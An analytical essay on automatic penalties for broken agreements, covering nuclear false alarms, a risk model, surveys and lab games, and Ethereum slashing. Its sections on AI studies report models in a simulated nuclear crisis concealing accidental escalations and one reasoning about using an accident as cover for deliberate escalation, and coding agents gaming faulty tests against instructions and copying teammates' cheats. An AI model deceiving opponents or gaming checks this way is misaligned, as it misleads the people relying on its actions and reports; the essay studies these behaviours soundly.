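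Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control center for the Soviet warning satellites when the system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. According to a Chatham House study of near nuclear use, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites matched. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a false alarm. No radar had confirmed the launches, and a first strike with only five missiles made little sense. The satellites were also new and had a poor record. Later assessments attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting onto their infrared sensors.

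Petrov may not have been the last barrier to a Soviet launch. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) thought it possible that the warnings went to the General Staff automatically. Chatham House believes that Soviet policy at the time was to launch under attack rather than on a warning alone, which fits Gennady Khromov's recollection that leaders had to wait for explosions before launching. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

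On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), Russian radar officers saw an object whose altitude and range closely matched those of an American Trident missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Even a single missile could have been the start of an attack, since a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might have blinded Russia's radars. Within minutes, the crew saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia. The Atomic Heritage Foundation adds that Russian satellites were still watching for American land-based missiles, so President Boris Yeltsin could probably see that no full-scale attack was under way.

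Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Podvig's view seems more convincing because it is based on how the Russian system works, whereas Yeltsin and the military had reasons to dramatize the event.

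PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* estimates that each of the four alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes.

### What an automatic trigger would have done

None of these warning systems could launch weapons by itself, so the table below is an inference from the data each one produced. It assumes that the trigger acts as soon as its condition is met.

| Condition for firing | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 | 1995 |
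|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning channel reports an attack | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Satellites and radars both detect the attack | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Nuclear explosions occur on home territory | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The 1995 entry in the first row is the least certain. It relies on a former Russian diplomat's account that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, and a trigger set to ignore single missiles would not have fired.

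In 1979 and 1980, much of the officers' work was comparing one source of data with another, which a machine can do. The four cases are therefore evidence against relying on a single channel, not against every kind of automation. But the second source has to be of a different kind. In 1983, more satellites added little protection, while the missing radar signal was a real clue.

Requiring both satellites and radars also lowers the detection rate (d), because the machine will not respond to an attack that only one kind of sensor can detect. It takes time as well, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning of a submarine attack would often leave leaders almost no time to decide.

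Governments may therefore relax the rule when they are most afraid. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that any two of them were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce a high-confidence warning. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A machine that followed the same rules would have a higher false-alarm rate (e) in a crisis than in its peacetime record.

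Designers could try to automate Petrov's reasoning too, for instance by adding a rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Chatham House points out that programmers can include such rules but cannot foresee every situation. A modern AI system might cope better with surprises. But as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes, people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, which makes it hard to be sure the conclusions are right.

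### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues used this record to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. They built a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In its simplest branch, three things have to happen:

1. A false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference.
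2. Officers promote it to a missile attack conference.
3. Leaders decide to launch.

The yearly risk from this branch is the number of alarms a year multiplied by the chances of promotion and launch. With invented numbers, one serious alarm a year, a 3% chance of promotion and a one-in-three chance of launch would give a risk of 1% a year. The total risk also includes other branches, which cover alarms that officers cannot resolve in time during a crisis and terrorist attacks that look like the start of a war.

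The model uses American alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 for both the United States and Russia. The paper takes once in 50 years as the most likely rate of crises as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. There are almost no data on whether leaders would launch. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) counts one relevant case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, and none in a crisis. The paper assigns an average probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has never happened in n cases, so the probability of a launch is one in three in calm times and one in two in a crisis.

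These figures mostly reflect how little we know. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin, it is not evidence of how leaders decide. Excluding it would raise the rule's calm-time probability from a third to a half, so the risk of a launch would seem higher because an alarm had turned out to be less serious.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. In the June 2013 preprint, the average result is a 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year, and the median is 0.9%. 90% of the results fall between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median would fall from 0.9%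 to 0.3%.

If the annual risk stayed constant for 42 years, the chance of war would be less than 1% at the bottom of the main range and about 95% at the top. The authors advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single number. They note that their median is close to an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer, who put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they took their crisis rates from Hellman's work.

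Barrett returned to the subject in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a 2016 RAND Corporation policy paper. According to Baum's (2020) summary, Barrett advises the United States to do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate the Dead Hand.

### What a clean record proves

Perimeter has been in service for about 42 years with no known accidental launch. If the chance of an accident is p each year, the chance of 42 years without one is (1 − p)⁴². Setting this equal to 5% gives

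p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9%

At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only yearly rates above about 7%. Barrett and colleagues apply the same formula to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and get an upper limit of 8% a year for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia.

This calculation assumes that Perimeter was always on, rather than only in crises. If it was on for a total of one year, the chance of an accident could be as high as 95% per year of operation, given the record. If it was on for a total of ten days, the chance could be as high as 26% per day. At that rate, an accident would be almost certain in a 13-day crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

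### Two readings of the near misses

Because we can learn so little from the absence of accidents, near misses are the main evidence, and people disagree about what they mean. Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 offered "considerable reassurance," because the system had let human judgment override a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly and the country had never been close to nuclear war. They considered it prudent to send the bomber crews to their planes, since that protected the bombers without committing anyone to an attack.

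Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, saw the same events as signs of a deeper problem. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual and so avoided asking what was wrong with the design and the organization. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means their effects spread before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

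The June 1980 alarm fits Perrow's theory well, because the false warning came from a test message that NORAD sent to make sure a real warning would get through. The repairs also support Sagan. In 1979 Brown assured Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Less than four months later, during a simulation at a radar that was not yet in service, the system treated a simulated target as real and NORAD convened a display conference (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *False Events*, 1980). The chip failed three months after that. By then Brown was warning Carter to expect another, unrelated malfunction someday.

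Officers stopped every one of these alarms, usually within minutes, which Brown's side can cite in its defense. But by the formula used for Perimeter, four successes in four serious alarms are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% per alarm. The successes also came in fairly calm conditions. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had identified the error, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed stray data.

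One side's precautions can also set off the other side's warnings. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule this out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Two automatic systems monitoring each other would have the same problem, and people would have less time to notice it.

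Sagan has the stronger argument on whether repairs can prevent the next false alarm, but it is less clear whether people can be relied on to stop it. The optimists' reading is hardly more encouraging than Sagan's for automatic penalties. Brown, Hart and Goldwater trusted the system because people judged the data before anything irreversible happened, and a fully automatic penalty removes those people.

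### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

Giving someone a veto may not be enough to restore that protection. During the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working.

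The operators accepted this classification within the minute they had. Their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

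Petrov had a few minutes to decide rather than one, and he had spent weeks helping to debug the main computer, so he knew how it could go wrong. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Blair, who knew him, thought Petrov had not been trained to accept a computer's assessment as final. Another officer might have deferred to the highest reliability rating, as the Patriot crew did to their machine.

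In the two American cases, officers could check NORAD's display against data directly from the sensors. The Patriot operators had little information beyond the machine's own assessment. A veto under those conditions may prevent very few mistaken firings. If operators approve nine out of ten false alarms, a machine that would have fired by mistake 1% of the time will still do so 0.9% of the time.

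## Experiments with people and with AI models

Researchers have tried to learn whether a rival takes an automatic threat more seriously than an ordinary one by asking people about an imaginary crisis. The history of Perimeter provides no evidence on this question because the Soviet Union kept the system secret.

### Whether people believe automatic threats

In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) described a hypothetical war in 2030 to British citizens and members of Parliament. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the rest of NATO have promised to defend. Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, adding only that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. All participants first read this vague warning and answered questions about it.

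They then read a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one variant, Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is real and, in the automatic variant, that the system is on.

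The first sample, in September 2023, was 800 citizens, split about evenly between the two variants. The automatic variant raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch, if NATO defied the threat, by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people less willing to defy Putin. Of those who read it, 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. But it also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO held back, by over 13 points.

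By the earlier condition for deterrence, these two increases should roughly cancel out. With a loss of 100, raising the detection rate (d) by 12.3 points adds 12.9 to the left-hand side of the condition, while raising the false-alarm rate (e) by 13 points subtracts 13.4. But opposition to defying Putin rose. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO backed down, so backing down would also end the risk of an accident. Under a standing mutual-destruction penalty, complying would not end that risk.

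In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey with about 1,060 citizens. They dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. People still found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third sample was 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. They read the milder wording, and each saw both variants in random order.

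| Average answer from the MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made no significant difference to the MPs' estimates of either deliberate or accidental use, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so acted cautiously. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

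I would put less weight on this result than on those from the citizens.

The sample was small, and the theory predicts that a different answer should have changed first. MPs also saw both variants, which may have led them to give matching answers and hidden any real difference in credibility. The milder wording is a less likely explanation, because citizens who read the same wording found the automatic threat more credible.

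Among the MPs, stating the nuclear threat openly had a larger effect than automating it. In the first sample of citizens, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an open threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. A treaty may therefore gain some credibility by spelling out its penalty, even before anyone builds a machine to enforce it.

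Citizens were randomly assigned to read one of the two variants, so the differences between the groups are good evidence that automation changes what people say about a threat. They are weaker evidence of what a government would do with missiles ready and allies demanding help. The scenario also states that the machine exists and is switched on, whereas a real government would worry about whether that was true. Putin's threat supports an invasion, while a mutual-destruction penalty protects an agreement that both sides have signed, and the MPs were not asked whether they would sign such an agreement.

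### How people respond to mistakes

Laboratory experiments can make people live with the results of their choices, although the stakes are small. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 volunteers at Harvard played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give a partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version of the game. Each match had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round, so matches averaged about eight rounds.

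The computer reversed players' choices one time in eight in the main versions, one time in 16 in another and never in a control version. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move. They could not tell whether a partner had cheated on purpose, and a state that receives an alarm about its rival faces much the same uncertainty.

A grim trigger works poorly when errors are this common, because it punishes a single defection forever. If each player errs one time in eight, two players who both mean to cooperate have only a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a mistake. If each errs one time in 16, the chance is 36%. Two players using grim triggers would therefore usually end up punishing each other over an accident.

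Most players were more patient than that. In the versions with frequent errors where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two defections before punishing and then offered to cooperate again. Others used a softened grim trigger, which stopped cooperating for good only after two or three defections. A partner who always means to cooperate has only a 1 in 64 chance of defecting by mistake in both of two consecutive rounds, so waiting for a second defection avoids punishing most accidents, but it also lets a deliberate cheat's first defection go unpunished.

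Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many also tried to restore cooperation after punishing. The evidence is clearer for waiting before punishing than for ending a punishment early. In games with errors, players went back to cooperating in 18% to 33% of the rounds after cooperation had broken down, which overlaps with the 6% to 28% in games without errors.

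Players cooperated less when errors were frequent. When cooperating gave the partner 8 points, they cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with errors one time in 16, and 59% with errors one time in eight. When it gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium and earned the most, so players who kept cooperating earned less. Forgiving errors cannot sustain an agreement whose benefits are too small for its error rate.

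Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online record of replications.

The experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues tests mutual-destruction penalties only indirectly, because no player had the option of ruining both. Its error rates are far higher than a treaty's designers would accept, and overlooking one defection cost a player only a few cents, while a state that overlooked a secret training run could lose the AI race. Still, the players who did well waited to see what their partner did next, which an irreversible penalty would rule out.

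### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If governments hand parts of a penalty system to AI, how AI models handle threats and accidents will matter too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead imaginary nuclear powers against one another. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

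On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

Threats usually failed. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and the opponent stepped back on the next turn after only 77 of them (27%). Nuclear strikes were no more effective. The game continued after 28 of them, and the opponent stepped back after only four.

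Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance. The count of failed threats doesn't fully support this, because it includes opponents who carried on as before instead of escalating. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often did less than it had threatened, so the failures partly reflect one model's reputation for bluffing.

Game theorists would also expect these threats to fail, because no model could bind itself in advance and each had to decide later whether to carry out its threat. The scoring encouraged escalation as well. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, although fighting wore down both sides' forces. The rules treated a nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a model that attacked alone could win. The game is therefore poor evidence about how AI models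 would behave under a penalty certain to ruin them both.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Players | How credible each found the other | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 against itself | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
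| Gemini 3 Flash against itself | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, yet they played all 40 turns without going beyond hints that they might use nuclear weapons. Gemini, which had low credibility, took a nuclear step soonest. Payne also offers a more plausible reading, that the effect of credibility depends on what opponents believe a player is committed to. Opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint, and other models took advantage of that restraint when they played against it.

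### Accidents that only one side can recognize

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a verbal one, the computer had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The affected model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Under the instructions, models could consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did. Opponents took the accidents as deliberate and as signs of an aggressive or unreliable character. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that an unintended escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, because the opponent would see both as part of a single plan.

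Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases involved GPT-5.2. Several of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but the main text attributes both cases to the accident rule. The appendix supports the main text. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below full nuclear war on the list of options, and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign, three steps below. An accident could raise a choice by one to three steps, so the rule can account for both cases.

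Two of the three wars were therefore accidents, but GPT-5.2 had already escalated far enough for an accident to take it to the top. Payne set the accident rate, so the number of wars is weak evidence about the real world. The models' silence about the accidents is more informative. Under an AI agreement, a state that knew its own equipment had malfunctioned could prevent a disaster by admitting it quickly, but these models did not tell the opponent. An admission might not have helped much, since the opponent could not check it.

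GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a fixed final turn. The median of its most aggressive action per game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, some of which warned of invasion or a coming first strike. If the effect is real, it matters for agreements with an end date, because a party that expects to lose when the agreement expires has less reason to hold back near the end.

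None of the models made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. A penalty that a party can avoid only by making a concession might therefore fail to deter models like these.

The three models are no longer current. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models. Payne expected this and presented the results as patterns to test again on later systems.

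### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

A larger study from August 2026 found models much less inclined to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.2. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

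In Payne's simulation, by contrast, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than individual decisions. An average game contained about 31 decisions, and if each carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one strike. Payne's scoring and more desperate scenarios may explain much of the rest.

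For an automatic penalty, the consistency of the answers matters more than their average. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, even though the situation was the same and the options were merely reordered. If such a model decided whether to carry out a penalty, neither party could predict its response to a given event. Such unpredictability might still deter, as Schelling's threats of risk do, but nobody would have chosen the level of risk.

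The models also treated countries differently, recommending nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a treaty, though, both parties would need to know that the same evidence would lead to the same verdict against either of them.

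Developers could make a model repeat its answer to an identical prompt by removing the randomness from its output, but small changes to the prompt could still change the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two countries were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When the country it was advising was already winning, the figures were 40% and 0%.

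Adding one sentence to the prompt could have as large an effect as translating all of it. An instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised Claude's launch rate in the winning position from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, mostly because they recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

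This is a poor test of mutual destruction because the opponent cannot retaliate. But it does show that inspectors would need to check more than which model an automatic system uses, because a state could make its half of the system much more or less likely to fire by editing a sentence that its rival never sees.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Many agreements among AI agents will have nothing to do with weapons. For example, large groups of agents may work or trade under a shared rule, and a protocol could destroy everyone's deposit if any agent broke the rule. Whether this penalty is sensible depends on how often agents break rules and whether they learn to do so from one another.

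In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

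Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. If agents in a group cheated independently at that rate, at least one would cheat in 25% of groups of four and 69% of groups of 16. In a group of 256, the chance of any cheating would stay below 1% only if each agent cheated no more than about once in 25,000 tasks.

In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's successful cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even before there was anything to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. The agents seem to have read it as permission to cheat, although their instructions still prohibited cheating. A mutual-destruction penalty needs a definition of a breach that every agent understands in the same way,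 and here one sentence was enough to make the rule unclear.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized. This is the closest the experiments come to testing deterrence, but it isn't very close, because the agents had no deposit to lose and nobody told them they would share a punishment. Agents with something at stake might cheat much less.

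Copying also changes how a penalty with poor detection would work. If a trigger catches 10% of violations, a single violation has a 90% chance of escaping detection. If 30 agents copy it and the trigger checks each one independently, the chance that none is caught falls to about 4%. The penalty would then probably go off, but only after the cheating had spread, and it would still ruin the agents who had refused to cheat. In theory, the first agent should foresee this and hold back, but the agents in these experiments more often explained their cheating by saying that the system had accepted the same thing before.

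False triggers were also a problem. Vaid used a program to flag suspected cheats, then had AI readers check the flags without knowing which experimental condition they came from. In the first experiment, the readers confirmed only 78% of the flags. If the program had controlled a mutual-destruction penalty, more than a fifth of its triggers would have been false. Because these early mistakes had destroyed nothing, Vaid could revise the program, and the readers confirmed at least 99.4% of its flags in the next six experiments.

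Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections. When one member of a team had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A shared penalty would give honest agents a strong reason to speak up early. That may be the best argument for one in this setting, though no experiment here tested it.

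Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. With warnings, it ended at 12%. That is a large improvement for most purposes, but it would not prevent a penalty that a single breach triggers.

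Some agents kept to the rule every time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's successful cheat, and all 3,055 agents behaved honestly on a second problem in the large networks. Even the second result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a cheating rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, a group of 256 independent agents would have a 22% chance of at least one breach on each task. Even a group of perfectly honest agents would be exposed to an outsider who joined in order to cheat, as Vaid's planted agent did, and who was willing to lose one deposit to destroy 255 others.

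## Automatic penalties already in use on blockchains and in public budgets

Since December 2020, Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has automatically destroyed the deposits of participants who break its rules. Every case is public, so researchers can count these penalties and often find out what triggered them, which they can't do for Perimeter.

### How slashing works

Ethereum relies on validators, which are computers that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. The owner of each validator deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency. A dishonest validator could sign two conflicting versions of the transaction history, such as one in which it pays a seller and one in which it keeps the money. Slashing destroys some or all of its deposit and expels it from the network. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists three offences:

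1. Proposing two different blocks for the same slot, a turn of 12 seconds.
2. Voting for two candidates for the same block.
3. Casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which would in effect change history.

Each offence leaves two contradictory messages signed with the offending validator's secret key, and anyone can check this evidence. The validator that puts it into a block earns a small reward.

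The penalty has three parts. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of a 2025 upgrade, sets the initial penalty at 1/4096 of the deposit, or about 0.0078 ETH for a deposit of 32. The offender then has to wait 36 days before it can withdraw the rest, and loses about 0.05 ETH over that time for missing votes, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from a staking company. On day 18 it also pays a correlation penalty:

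Correlation penalty = B × 3S/T, up to a maximum of B

B is the validator's deposit, S is the total deposit of all validators slashed in the 36 days around its offence, and T is the total deposit of all active validators. T was 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). A validator with 32 ETH would therefore lose the following amounts:

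| Deposits slashed in the same 36 days | Correlation penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.00007 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 1% of the total | 0.96 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 5% of the total | 4.8 ETH | 4.86 ETH |
| One third of the total | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

A validator that contradicts itself alone loses about 0.2% of its deposit, but if validators holding a third of all deposits do so together, they lose their entire deposits. The penalty grows with the size of the group because one validator can do little harm, while a large group may be trying to rewrite the ledger.

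Slashing isn't quite a mutual-destruction penalty, because validators that keep the rules lose nothing. Polkadot, another blockchain, comes closer. According to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, people who back a validator with their own money lose between 0.01% and 100% of it when that validator offends. Reforms planned for 2026 affect how Polkadot treats these backers.

### Mistakes and attacks

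Rated, a company that tracks validators, counts 573 slashed validators in its running tally, *Slashings*, including some from 2026. Nearly all seem to have been slashed because of mistakes. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* counted 414 in February 2024 and attributed them all to operational errors, as far as Consensys knew. Benjamin Edgington's technical guide, eth2book.info's *Part 2*, traces every case but one to operators who ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to keep a backup ready. If both machines are on, both vote, and their votes can conflict.

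On September 10, 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a staking company. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), monitors noticed the slashings at 13:17, SSV reached Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr acknowledged the problem and shut down the affected operators at 13:45. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that maintenance staff had accidentally started a second copy of the validators. Another validator, with a different owner, had been slashed earlier that day for a reason SSV couldn't establish. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300, and estimated total losses of more than $52,000. But 0.3 ETH is almost exactly the combined initial penalty for 39 validators, so the real total was probably much smaller.

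An earlier case, in April 2023, had the same cause. Izzy's *Post Mortem* reports that the operator RockLogic lost 11 validators after copying their keys into two active clusters. In 2026, six validators working with Lido, a service that pools people's deposits, were also slashed. Lido's *[Incident] Minor CSM Operator Slashing* expected a total loss of less than 1 ETH, which the operator's bond would cover, and the cause was still under investigation.

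The exception in Edgington's guide is a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes what is probably the same attack and puts the loss at $20 million. A deposit of 32 ETH was then worth less than $60,000, so even losing all of it would not have deterred the attacker.

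If that was the only deliberate offence, more than 99% of slashings punished mistakes, even though Ethereum's documentation describes the offences as "very difficult to do accidentally." These slashings were false triggers in the sense that the rule exists to stop attacks, although the operators did break the rule and the signatures proved it.

Ethereum's designers expected some carelessness. Edgington notes that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, wanted the rule against proposing two blocks partly to discourage people from running a main machine and a backup at once. But *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that only 18 of the first 248 slashings were for breaking this rule, while the other 230 were for votes.

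Slashing may deter attacks even if a high share of penalties fall on mistakes, because a penalty that deterred every attacker would punish only mistakes. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without slashing.

Ethereum's developers made the penalty for isolated offences much milder. They raised the initial penalty in steps from 1/128 of the deposit to 1/32, or 1 ETH, then cut it to 1/4096, partly because the 2025 upgrade let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. Under the old rule, one mistake could then have cost 64 ETH. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) had proposed keeping the initial penalty constant or making it grow more slowly than the deposit. Edgington thought the initial penalty had only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly, and wanted to abolish it.

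### From one validator's error rate to the network's

Consensys counted 414 slashings among the roughly 1,174,000 validators that had ever joined, or about one for every 2,800 validators over a little more than three years. Many of those validators had joined recently, so the yearly rate is higher than dividing by three suggests, but it is still low.

Slashing is routine across Ethereum as a whole. Rated counts 151 days with at least one slashing, or about one day in every two weeks. If Ethereum had destroyed every validator's deposit whenever one validator offended, the first careless operator would have ended the network.

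The mistakes also cluster by operator. Three companies, Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr, account for 257 of the 573 slashed validators, and the largest incident involved 77. An operator that makes an error on one machine often makes it on all of them, so the chance of an accident depends more on the number of independent operators than on the number of machines.

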